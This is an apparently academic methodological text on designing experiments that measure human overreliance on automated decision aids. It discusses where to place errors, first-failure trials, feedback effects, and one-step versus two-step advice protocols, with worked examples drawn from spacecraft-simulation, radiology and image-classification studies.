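Measuring W at several error rates also guards against the most common mistake in applying these studies, which is to assume that W stays the same at the deployed rate. A researcher who had run only the 25% condition would take W as 40% and predict 0.05 × 0.40 × 1,000 = 20 wrong recommendations followed at a deployed rate of 5%. The true figure in this example is 30, because people check less when the aid is better. Laboratory studies with high error rates may therefore underestimate how often people follow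 each error of a good system, even when they exaggerate the total harm. The number of participants needed at each rate depends on how many error trials each person can see. If the budget allows only two rates, one should be the deployed rate and the other should be above the point where checking becomes worth the effort, because W ought to drop there if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit at all.

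## Placing the errors and testing the first failure

Two experiments with the same aid, cases and error rate can get different results because the errors come at different points in the sequence. A participant who sees an error on the first trial has no opinion of the aid yet, while one who sees an error on the twentieth trial, after nineteen correct answers, has had good reason to stop checking.

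### Why the first failure happens only once

A first-failure trial is the first trial on which the aid is wrong, after a run of correct advice. It is the closest a laboratory comes to the situation that worries people about dependable aids, in which the aid makes a mistake and the user has never seen it fail. Each participant has only one such trial, so an experiment with 100 people yields at most 100 first-failure responses, however long the session lasts.

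Many experiments barely test the first failure. If an aid is wrong on eight of sixteen cases, as in the hotel-review study, and the order is random, 77% of participants will see an error within the first two cases, and only about 1% will see at least five correct answers before the first wrong one. If instead 5% of advice is wrong at random, about 36% of participants would see no error in 20 cases, and the rest would see their first after runs of correct advice that vary widely in length. Researchers who want to study the first failure therefore have to place it deliberately.

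### Five or twenty correct diagnoses beforehand

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) placed the aid's error in four different ways. Their 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. It ran by itself until something broke, such as a valve, and a red alarm came on. An aid then displayed a diagnosis and, if the student confirmed it, carried out the repair. Students could first check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds after a mouse click. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking took time away from these tasks.

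Before using the aid, the students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and only those who passed a test on a second day could continue. On the third day the researchers introduced the aid, which was right throughout a short practice. They told students that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to cross-check. They also told everyone that the session would last five half-hour blocks, so that nobody would expect the critical failure at the end.

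The session lasted one block or four. The aid gave 5 correct diagnoses before the critical failure in two of the groups and 20 in the other two. Within each pair, the aid also gave one group a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | 5 correct diagnoses before the critical failure | 20 correct diagnoses before it | Total |
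|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

About 20% of students followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the aid's first, and about 5% when it was the second. Reichenbach and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03). An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence is weaker than they report. If one fewer student had followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, the p-value would have been 0.09.

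The length of the run made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected trust to build up and checking to decline. Among students with no earlier failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones (14%) than after 5 (27%). With 22 people in each group, though, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 37 percentage points to a rise of 10. The longer run took two hours instead of half an hour, so those students were more tired but also more practised, and the two effects may have offset each other.

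Reichenbach and colleagues tracked trust and checking in the two groups that worked for four blocks. Students who received a wrong diagnosis at the start lost much of their trust in the aid and regained their initial level only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over the session, they opened 97.4% of the displays they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among students who had experienced no failure. The two groups took about the same time to accept or reject a diagnosis.

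The researchers conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. The checking data support this, but the error data are less clear. After 5 correct diagnoses, an earlier failure cut the number of misled students from six to none. After 20, it cut the number from three to two, which is no evidence that the protection lasted.

### Three routes to the same mistake

The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis. The researchers then asked the student which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which displays they had opened and what they had read there. By comparing the answers with the log of mouse clicks, the researchers could work out how each of the 11 misled students had gone wrong.

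Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the displays they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but it was much lower. The eleventh student had read everything and remembered it correctly but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

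Researchers often use clicks or time on a page to judge whether people checked the advice. By that measure, five of the 11 misled students had checked it fully. Asking people what they saw shows whether they really checked, but only if the question comes straight after the decision. Being asked also alerts them that the trial was special, so a researcher can ask only once, at the end.

### One data set in two papers

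*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments with the same simulation. The second, with 88 engineering students (65 men and 23 women), has the same data set as the 2010 paper, since every cell of the table and the test statistics match. A review that included both papers would therefore count these students twice.

The first experiment is separate and, unlike the other, includes a group without the aid. Of its 56 students, 14 diagnosed every fault by hand and 42 worked with one of three versions of the aid. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. On the same fault, 13 of the 14 unaided students found the right answer. Accuracy was 93% without the aid and 57% with it, so the wrong diagnosis eliminated about 39% of the correct answers students would otherwise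 have given. The three versions of the aid did not differ detectably, but each had only 14 users.

Eleven of the 18 misled students had opened all the displays they needed, and their viewing times suggest why they still missed the error. While the aid was right, students who were later misled spent as long on each display as the others. When the readings contradicted the diagnosis, the students who noticed slowed down sharply, while the misled students kept their usual pace.

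These two experiments used the same spacecraft simulation and almost the same run of correct advice. In one, 43% of students followed the first wrong diagnosis, while in the other 14% to 27% did, depending on the group. Manzey and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments from their laboratory, in which 21% and 75% followed it. Chance is unlikely to explain so wide a range. Each spacecraft experiment used a single critical fault to measure how many students were misled, so the result depends heavily on which fault the researchers chose and how hard its symptoms were to read. Researchers can reduce this dependence by preparing several critical cases and giving different ones to different participants.

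### Early or late in a session

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman varied when the failure occurred. Participants monitored an automatic system for half an hour, during which it failed once. Among those who were also steering and managing fuel in a flight simulation, more detected the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those who only had to monitor the simulation detected it equally well in both periods.

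This pattern could reflect fading alertness as well as growing trust, because a third group, which performed a simple visual watching task, also did worse late in the session. People who watch a dull display for half an hour become less alert, whatever they think of the machine. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs an unaided group that faces the same event at the same minute. Molloy and Parasuraman made a comparison of this kind and found that people who also had the other tasks were worse at noticing a single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control.

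More recent work is mostly about how early errors affect trust. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and their relatives, each with a species name supposedly chosen by an image classifier. The names were wrong for 21 of the photographs. Some people saw all the correctly named photographs first, and the others saw all the wrongly named ones first. Of the 111 people whose data were analysed, about half had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. They rated their trust after every five photographs.

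Among the people with training, those who saw the errors first trusted the classifier less on average across the session. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. An unbiased person, whose trust always equaled the share of names that had been right so far, would average 80% trust over the eight ratings with the right names first and 17% with the wrong names first, because the classifier's record was better for most of the session when the right names came first.

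People's final estimates are better evidence, since by then everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. Trained people who had seen the right names first still estimated the classifier's accuracy as higher than those who had seen the wrong names first. In their comments, 21 of the 28 trained people in the right-first group described their trust as falling, while only 8 of the 27 in the wrong-first group described theirs as rising. One person in the wrong-first group noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous".

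The order of the errors made no detectable difference to the novices, who overrated the classifier either way. They could not tell a wrong species name from a right one, so they did not notice a run of errors. Nourani and colleagues measured trust and did not ask anyone to make decisions with the classifier's help, so the results cannot show how often early errors would keep people from following wrong advice.

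Other findings on early and late errors seem to conflict. *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, an Indiana University project summary, reports that people lose more trust when an AI errs early and tend to forgive later errors. In a student project from the Berlin University Alliance, participants gave higher trust ratings when the error came early, but its timing made no difference to how far they followed the advice. The students suspected that many participants had not noticed the error.

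The timing of the questionnaire could produce such a conflict. If people rate the aid at the end of a session, they remember a late error more clearly than an early one followed by a run of correct answers. Ratings after every trial avoid this problem. PNNL (2025), a US government laboratory, describes an experiment in which people rated a language model after each trivia answer. Trust dropped immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable the answers were. Three strategies for repairing trust did not differ in how well they worked.

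Whatever the timing, a trust rating can change while behaviour stays the same, as in the Berlin project, or recover while checking stays high, as among the engineering students. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) used willingness to follow advice as its outcome, which is closer to reliance than a trust rating is.

### Wrong or missing advice at the first failure

Comparing two kinds of error at the first failure requires separate groups, because people who have met one kind are no longer naive when they meet the other. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, point out that earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice mixed up the type of error with how much people expected an error. In their process-control simulation, the aid worked perfectly for several trials and then failed unexpectedly,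 giving one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group never had the aid.

Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. Wickens and colleagues conclude that wrong advice is the more serious error, and that aids should indicate low confidence when the situation is uncertain.

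This result probably does not extend to silent alarms. People waiting for a diagnosis will usually notice that none has come and can start working it out themselves. But when an alarm fails to sound, as the monitor sometimes did in Skitka's cockpit experiment, people can't tell its silence from normal operation, so nothing prompts them to check.

### Outcome feedback and carryover

Carryover is the effect of an earlier trial on behaviour in later ones. An error can make people more suspicious of the aid only if they notice it. They may catch it themselves, as the trained entomologists could, or learn of it from outcome feedback, which gives the right answer after a trial.

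Some feedback is part of the task. In the spacecraft simulation, the alarm turned green after a correct repair and stayed red after a wrong one, so a student who accepted the wrong diagnosis at the start of the session soon learned of the error. All the students in the groups with an earlier failure, including any who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, had therefore learned that the aid could fail.

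An invented example shows how much feedback can change a result. Suppose 40% of people follow a wrong recommendation if they have never noticed the aid making a mistake, and 10% do if they have. Suppose also that anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation has noticed the mistake, while anyone who follows it finds out after the trial if there is feedback and otherwise remains unaware. The table gives the share of people who follow each of four wrong recommendations.

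| Design | First error | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critical trial | 40% | – | – | – | 40% |
| Four errors, no feedback | 40% | 22% | 15% | 12% | 22% |
| Four errors, with feedback | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Practice error with feedback, then four errors | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The same people with the same habits have an overreliance rate of 40%, 22%, 18% or 10%, depending only on the experiment's design. All four figures are correct. The 40% rate describes people meeting their first failure, and the 10% rate describes people who know from experience that the aid can fail. If a paper reports only an average, readers need the number of errors and the feedback rule to know which group it describes.

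Feedback on correct advice increases reliance. In Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching study, it left people more easily misled by later wrong labels. People also learn the task from feedback, so they may reject later errors because they have improved at it, not because they distrust the aid.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave participants 30 problems. On each one, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's prediction and confidence score, answered again, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

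The difference in these figures may partly reflect differences between doctors rather than carryover from one trial to the next, because doctors who are inclined to trust any AI supply more of the high-trust trials. Comparing each doctor's high-trust trials with the same doctor's low-trust trials would remove the effect of those differences.

After an error, trust can recover only if people can see that the aid is now doing well. Pareek and colleagues (2024) note that people may not see this when the AI has more expertise than they do. A person who can't judge the answers can't recognise the improvement, just as Nourani's novices could not recognise the errors.

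An unnoticed error can still affect later behaviour by teaching people the wrong answer. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a consistently biased aid went on to make its errors when they did the task alone. This carryover is strongest when people don't notice the error. A design that puts an unaided block after an aided one can therefore underestimate how accurate people are without help, and make the aid look less harmful than it was.

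Feedback outside the laboratory often arrives late, and someone who learns only that the outcome was bad may blame the wrong piece of advice. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) had people play six games with advice from several AI advisors, and asked them after each game in which situations each advisor had given a wrong suggestion. A question like this lets the researcher separate the errors people noticed from those they missed, but asking it repeatedly will make people look out for errors.

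### Errors during training

A researcher can also put errors into the practice trials. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues (2008), in which people who had experienced failures of the aid during training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. The early failure in the 2010 experiment had a similar effect, and both results suggest that experiencing a failure affects people in a way that a warning does not. All the students who used the aid in the two spacecraft experiments had been told that it was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses, but 27 of the 86 who encountered its first failure after a run of correct diagnoses still followed it.

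Whether to include practice errors depends on whom the experiment is meant to represent. People who have used a chatbot for a year have almost certainly seen it make a mistake, so testing people who have never seen the aid fail would overstate how easily such users are misled. Error-free practice is more realistic for a new diagnostic system on its first day in a hospital. It is also more common, perhaps because demonstrations tend to show a system working. Researchers who test whether seeing errors reduces overreliance should use different errors in practice and in the test, because participants may otherwise learn only to spot one particular mistake.

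### Comparing placement schemes

| Placement | What it estimates | How an order effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, different for each person | average reliance over first and later errors | people follow fewer errors as they meet more of them |
| One fixed order for everybody | reliance on these cases in this sequence | as a difference between cases |
| Counterbalanced blocks | the difference between two aids or conditions, averaged over both orders | the difference depends on which block came first |
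| Errors during practice | reliance among people who know the aid can fail | only in comparison with a group whose practice was error-free |
| One critical trial at the end | reliance at the first failure | only in comparison with groups that had shorter or longer runs |

Random order is a sensible default when the aid errs often and users will know that it does. It spreads the effects of fatigue and practice evenly over correct and incorrect advice. The researcher can plot how often people follow the first error, the second and so on, and how often they accept correct advice before and after an error. If people accept correct advice less often right after an error, they have lost trust in the aid generally instead of learning to spot its mistakes.

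That analysis can show carryover where there is none. Suppose half of all people are careful and follow 10% of wrong advice, the other half are careless and follow 50%, and nobody ever changes. Of 100 people, 70 reject the first error, and 24% of those 70 follow the second. Of the 30 who followed the first, 43% follow the second. Catching an error seems to have made people more careful, but those who caught it were already more likely to be careful. To measure carryover properly, researchers have to decide at random who meets an early error, as Reichenbach and colleagues did.

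A fixed order has the opposite weakness. Every participant meets the same case in the same position, so if people follow the third error less often than the first, the third may just be easier to spot. Fixed orders are still useful for building trust before a test. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, followed by 40 of which 12 were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The 45.5% is an average over all 12 errors, so if readers became more suspicious as the errors accumulated, the first error had a larger effect than the average.

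Counterbalanced blocks suit comparisons in which each person uses two versions of an aid. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for mines with an automated detector that raised false alarms on 12% of mine-free trials in one 100-trial block and 24% in another. Half of the participants started with each version. The researchers adjusted how many mines each version missed so that both were right 83% of the time, and added two blocks without the detector to track how people improved with practice.

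Counterbalancing cancels an order effect only if the effect is equally strong in both orders. Averaging the two orders does not recover the true difference if people who have just had many false alarms keep ignoring the detector in the next block, while people who started with the quieter version carry nothing over. The simplest check is to analyse the first block alone, as if each person had used only one version. This removes carryover but discards half the data.

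A single critical trial at the end gives the cleanest measure of the first failure, and lets the researcher stop the session and ask people what they saw. It also takes the most work per response, as two hours of simulation and two days of preparation produced one answer per student. A researcher who can do without the interruption can get more from the same people by placing the critical trial after a run of correct advice and then continuing with further errors in random order. The researcher can then analyze the first error separately and use the later ones to see how reliance changes once people know the aid can fail.

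## What one-step and two-step protocols can measure

The two standard protocols differ in when people see the advice. In the one-step protocol, the case and the advice appear together and the person answers once. In the two-step protocol, the person answers, sees the advice and may then revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step protocol and four used the one-step, so at least two used both.

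### Screen by screen

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ran both protocols with the same task in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*. People recruited online identified objects in noisy photographs by choosing one of sixteen categories, such as "truck" or "dog". The right-hand column of the screen was reserved for the aid.

On a one-step trial, that column showed all sixteen categories, with darker shading for those the aid rated more probable. The person chose a category, rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and then learned the right answer. The researchers recorded one answer and one confidence rating per trial.

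On a two-step trial, the aid's column was blank while the person first chose a category and rated their confidence. Then the shading appeared, and the person chose and rated again before learning the right answer. This gave the researchers two answers and two confidence ratings.

Neither a one-step nor a two-step protocol by itself shows whether a person read the advice, so someone who never looked at it can't be distinguished from someone who read and rejected it. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, added a check for this to a two-step trial. When the aid's prediction and a short explanation appeared, participants had to select the features that the explanation had highlighted before they could give a final answer.

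The one-step protocol also can't show whether people formed their own view before adopting the aid's. In defining reliance, Guo and colleagues assume that people can make their own prediction, that the researcher knows it, and that people consult the recommendation before deciding. Only a two-step trial records people's own predictions directly.

### One case in both protocols

Suppose the aid gives wrong advice on a yes-or-no case that 40 of 100 people would get wrong alone, and 60 of 100 get it wrong with the advice.

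A researcher using the one-step protocol sees only the 60 wrong answers. To learn that 40 people would have erred anyway, the researcher needs a second, randomly assigned group of 100 who judge the case without advice. The groups differ by 20 wrong answers, so the advice misled 20 of the 60 people who would have been right alone, an overreliance rate of 33%.

This calculation assumes that the wrong advice moved nobody from a wrong answer to the right one. Wrong advice can occasionally help someone, for example if its reasons are so weak that they draw attention to the right answer, or if the person distrusts the aid and does the opposite. The table shows three ways the same group totals could arise.

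| | Right alone, wrong with advice | Wrong alone, right with advice | Wrong with advice, in total | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves away from the advice | 20 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 | 33% |
| A few people do | 25 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 60 | 42% |
| Everybody reverses their answer | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 | 100% |

The last row is absurd as psychology, but the group totals can't rule it out. The one-step estimate of 33% is therefore a minimum.

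Econometricians have studied the same problem with persuasive messages. The persuasion rate is the share of people a message moves to act, among those who would not have acted without it. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains that the data give only a range for this rate, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. If the message can move people in only one direction, the rate equals the lowest value in that range. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) shows that for a yes-or-no outcome, this minimum stays the same even if researchers don't know who received the message. The 33% is therefore still a minimum if some of the 100 never looked at the advice.

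Whether the one-direction assumption is reasonable depends on the aid. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) consider what a hiring manager would decide if an algorithm recommended hiring an applicant, recommended rejecting them or made no recommendation. Managers can ignore the recommendation, comply with it, defy it, or change their decision in the same way whichever recommendation they see. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that no manager does either of the last two, but accept that defiance would make sense if the algorithm recommended bad candidates. In an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, some participants may well conclude that they should defy it.

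The two-step protocol doesn't need this assumption because the same people answer twice. The researcher records 60 right and 40 wrong first answers, then counts who changes. In the first row of the table, 20 people switch to the wrong answer, and in the second, 25 switch to it and five switch away. Analysts usually leave out those five because their first answers matched the advice, but reporting them would show how safe the one-direction assumption is for one-step studies of the same task.

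The two-step protocol also gives a more precise estimate for the same number of people. In a one-step study with 200 participants, 100 get advice and 100 don't, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33% estimate runs from about 11% to 50%. In a two-step study, all 200 see the advice, and the interval runs from about 25% to 42%.

The two-step estimate also assumes that the first answer is what the person would have given without the aid, and that the advice caused the switch. But the person might have changed their mind simply from looking at the case again. If three of the 20 who switched would have done so after a second look alone, the advice misled only 17. A group that looks twice without advice would show how often people switch on their own.

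### What the one-step protocol misses

A one-step study can't show whether the advice changed any individual answer. Of the 60 people who got the case wrong with advice, 40 would have been wrong anyway and the advice misled the other 20, but the data don't show who is in which group. So the researcher can't ask the misled people what convinced them, or test whether they spent less time on the case.

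The same limit applies when researchers randomise cases instead of people, for example by showing a judge a risk score for some defendants and not others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a 2024 statistical framework, shows that this design identifies the difference in error rates between decisions with and without a recommendation. The design does not identify which decisions the recommendation changed.

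Without a no-advice group, a one-step study can report only how often people agreed with the aid. The single-advisor groups in Tsuchiya and Baba's study show how little we can learn from that figure. Each group had 26 to 30 people, who made 50 yes-or-no predictions with an aid that was right 70% of the time.

| Prediction | Final answer matched the advice | Switched to the advice after disagreeing | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
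|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 86% | 54% | 51% |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 80% | 33% | 27% |
| Will this speed-dater want to meet their partner again? | 82% | 43% | 44% |

Reliance on the aid, measured by agreement alone, was almost the same in all three tasks, but people gave up right answers for wrong advice almost twice as often when predicting income as when predicting reoffending. This difference doesn't show up in agreement because, judging from the first two columns, about 70% of first answers already matched the advice in every task.

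### What the two-step protocol misses

A two-step study can't detect reliance when the first answer already matches the advice (the bottom rows of the earlier outcome table). In the worked example, this is true of the 40 people who were wrong from the start. Some of them may have been unsure and would have reconsidered if the aid had not confirmed their mistake. In that case the aid kept them from the right answer, but the data show only that they gave the same answer twice.

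Confidence ratings can reveal part of this effect. In the speed-dating task, the average confidence of participants with one advisor rose from 3.50 before the advice to 3.81 after it, on a scale from 0 to 6. These averages combine trials on which the aid agreed with the person and trials on which it disagreed. Reporting the change separately for people whose first answer matched wrong advice would show how much the aid raised their confidence in their mistakes.

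The two-step protocol also doesn't detect when people put less effort into their first answer because they know advice is coming. Suppose that 60 of 100 people would get the case right without an aid, but only 50 do so on their first answer when they expect advice. If a third of those 50 then switch to the wrong advice, about 67 people end up wrong, compared with 40 in a group without an aid. Only 17 of the 27 additional errors appear in the two-step data as switches to the advice. The other ten are already in the first answers, where they can't be distinguished from ordinary mistakes.

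A one-step study with a no-advice group would count all 27, because it compares people who have an aid with people who don't. Its estimate includes every effect of the aid on the answer, such as making people careless, while the two-step estimate includes only effects that occur after the advice appears.

The aid's advice on earlier trials can also influence participants' first answers. In a study by von Felten and colleagues, participants increasingly named dengue before seeing the advice. The researchers noticed this only after registering their analysis plan. They then added the trial number to the analysis to distinguish following the advice on one trial from gradually adopting the aid's bias.

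Researchers can measure both effects in a two-step study by adding a group that never has the aid and comparing its answers with the aided group's first answers. A separate problem is that giving a first answer may change how people treat the advice that follows.

### Inferring the missing first answer

Tejeda and colleagues consider the one-step protocol closer to how people use aids at work. To measure reliance in it without asking for a first answer, they used each person's unaided performance on other images to estimate what that person would probably have answered without the aid.

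In their one-step experiment, 60 people each judged 256 images in four rounds. In each round, they judged 48 images with the aid and then 16 without it. The images varied widely in difficulty. Each image appeared with the aid for some people and without it for others.

The first stage of the model uses only the 64 unaided trials per person. It estimates the ability a of each person, the difficulty d of each image, and s, which is how sharply the image separates strong from weak participants. These give θ, the probability that a particular person gets a particular image right alone:

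log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

The second stage covers the aided trials. The model treats people as if they had first chosen an answer in their heads. If that answer matches the advice, they keep it. If it differs, they switch to the advice with probability α, and otherwise stay with their own answer. For a yes-or-no case with wrong advice, this gives:

Share answering wrongly = (1 − θ) + θ × α

In the worked example, θ is 0.6 and 60% answer wrongly, so 0.4 + 0.6α = 0.6 and α is one third, the same as before. The model's advantage is that it makes this calculation for every person and image. Suppose two people both follow wrong advice, and α is one third for both. If one would have been right alone 90% of the time, there is a 75% chance that the advice misled them. If the other would have been right only 30% of the time, the chance is about 13%. These probabilities don't establish whether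 the advice misled either person, but a researcher could use them to study who is likely to have been misled.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on the model's assumptions that people look at the images as carefully when the aid is on the screen as when it isn't, that nobody reacts to the advice by choosing a third answer, and that people approach the aid the same way throughout the session.

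Another assumption is that a person's wrong answers fall evenly on the other 15 categories. If θ is 0.6, the person would match the aid's wrong answer by chance less than 3% of the time. However, people and classifiers may both mistake a blurred truck for a car. If 35% of people's answers matched the wrong advice, the model would give an α of about 33%. But if half of people's own mistakes fell on the aid's label, the true figure would be only 19%.

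The model's main limitation for research on overreliance is that α can vary with the person's confidence, the aid's confidence and the aid's overall accuracy, but not with whether the advice is right. The model therefore assumes that, for any given levels of their own and the aid's confidence, people accept right and wrong advice equally often. To learn whether an interface helps people spot errors, a researcher would have to estimate α separately for right and wrong advice.

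In one of two checks of the model, Tejeda and colleagues hid a tenth of each participant's one-step answers at a time and predicted them from the rest. The predictions followed all the main trends but somewhat underestimated how much the aid improved accuracy.

Second, they ran a two-step experiment with 75 other people, who each judged 192 images, and counted how often people switched when their first answer differed from the advice. The pattern was similar to the one they had inferred from the one-step data using the model. In both, people took more advice when they were unsure, when the aid was confident, and when they had a more accurate aid. Accuracy with the three versions of the aid was 57%, 62% and 68% in the one-step experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the two-step one.

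This is encouraging, but the rates themselves differed somewhat. The comparison was also between different groups of people, so it can't show that the model is right about any particular person. Participants learned the right answer after every trial, which may have helped them settle on a consistent way of using the aid. The model may do worse without that feedback.

### Variants

**Advice on request.** The aid gives its answer only if the person asks for it. This shows who wants help, but the people who ask may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people can request the wrong advice in the worked example. Fifty request it, and 35 of them answer wrongly, compared with 10 of the 50 who don't request it. The requesters' error rate is 70%, against 40% in the no-advice group, which suggests that the advice misled half of the requesters who would otherwise have been right.

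That comparison is misleading because the requesters would have made more errors even without advice. If the offer of advice made no difference to people who ignored it, those people account for ten of the 40 expected errors and the requesters for the other 30. Without the advice, 20 of the 50 requesters would therefore have been right, and the advice misled five of them, or 25%. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* calls the equivalent figure for messages the local persuasion rate because it describes only people who receive the message as a result of the offer.

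With delayed advice, people see the case first and the advice after a pause, without having to answer in between. They have time to form a view, but the researcher doesn't learn what it is, so this variant needs a no-advice group, just as the one-step protocol does.

**Advice only upon disagreement.** The person answers first, and the aid responds only if its answer is different. This saves time and keeps every trial that counts towards the overreliance rate. But participants soon work out that silence means agreement, so the 40 people who were wrong from the start still receive confirmation. Participants also know that any advice they see contradicts their answer, which may make it harder to dismiss than advice that appears every time.

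**Separate unaided blocks.** Each person does some cases with the aid and others without it, as in Tejeda's one-step experiment. This gives a baseline for each person without interrupting the aided trials. However, McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people may decide differently when an available algorithm gives no recommendation than when there is no algorithm at all. They might, for example, put more effort into the cases on which they get no help. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that withholding advice on some cases made people rely more on the advice they did receive. Unaided trials could therefore change behaviour on the aided ones.

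Researchers can have people judge a set of cases alone, then judge the same cases with advice after enough time to forget their first answers. This gives two answers from each person on each case without making them commit to an answer just before seeing the advice. But people contradict themselves even without advice. Suppose 60 of 100 people judge a case correctly at first. Weeks later, without any aid, 12 of those 60 answer wrongly and 12 of the other 40 answer correctly. The group's accuracy hasn't changed, but if the second session had included wrong advice that everyone ignored, the study would count the 12 new errors as overreliance, a rate of 20%. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by having some participants judge the cases twice without the aid.

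## How asking for a first judgment changes the result

Asking people for their own answer first may change how they treat the advice, though the two-step protocol assumes it doesn't. A radiologist who has just recorded "no fracture" could find the aid's warning easier to dismiss than one who sees the warning beside the image. Researchers call it reactivity when measuring a behaviour changes it. Reactivity could affect most of the field, since the two-step protocol is by far the more common one.

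### Sticking to an answer or thinking harder

The one-step protocol probably has its own distortion, anchoring. People tend to judge by adjusting from the first reference point they see, which is the advice when it is on the screen from the start. They may also look at the case less carefully.

In the two-step protocol, the person answers first, and that answer can become the anchor. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, suggest that people find it hard to reverse a decision because they have invested effort in it, look for evidence that confirms it, and regret reversals more, even when the reversal improves the outcome. Reopening a finished analysis also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

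Other researchers ask for a first answer because they expect it to improve judgment. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe four designs known as cognitive forcing, meant to make people think for themselves. People must request the advice, answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or work from an explanation without a recommendation. If answering first works, people should get better at spotting wrong advice and still benefit from right advice.

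When the advice is wrong, people who stick to their first answer can be right as often as people who think harder. The invented figures below show how many of 100 people answer a two-option case correctly. Without advice, 60 of them do.

| | No advice | One-step | Two-step, if people stick to first answers | Two-step, if people think harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 60 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
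| Advice is wrong | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Average, with 25% of advice wrong | 60 | 70 | 65 | 72.5 |

In both two-step columns, ten more people than in the one-step group resist the wrong advice. In the third column, however, this is because people have become less likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. They lose as many right answers when the advice is right as they save when it is wrong, so average accuracy falls unless at least half of the advice is wrong. A researcher who looked only at the wrong-advice row would miss this loss and report that asking for a first answer reduces overreliance.

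### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato and colleagues compared the protocols with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist reviewed 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. The aid showed a confidence score for every finding and a red flag on those scored 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this information with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal it and could revise their diagnoses.

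Ten to thirteen radiologists had labelled each image, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had marked it. By that standard, 7% of findings were present. The aid flagged 11%, and nearly half of its flags were wrong.

Radiologists accepted 71% of flagged findings in the one-step group and 65% in the two-step group. The one-sided p-value for the difference was 0.07, below the lenient significance threshold of 0.1 that the researchers had set.

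The radiologists in the two-step group changed 70 of their 10,560 judgments. That rate understates how often they revised their judgments when the aid disagreed, because on most judgments they and the aid already agreed that the finding was absent. The 70 changes amount to 5% of the cases in which they disagreed. In 47 of the 70, a radiologist adopted a flagged finding that they had not reported at first. These 47 were about one in ten of the flagged findings that the radiologists had initially left out, and adopting them raised the group's acceptance rate from 61% to 65% of about 1,160 flags.

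If the 61% shows what radiologists would have found without the aid, the flags added about 10 points in the one-step group and 4 in the two-step group, so the two-step protocol measured less than half as much influence from the same flags. But with so few radiologists, the 6-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 8 points.

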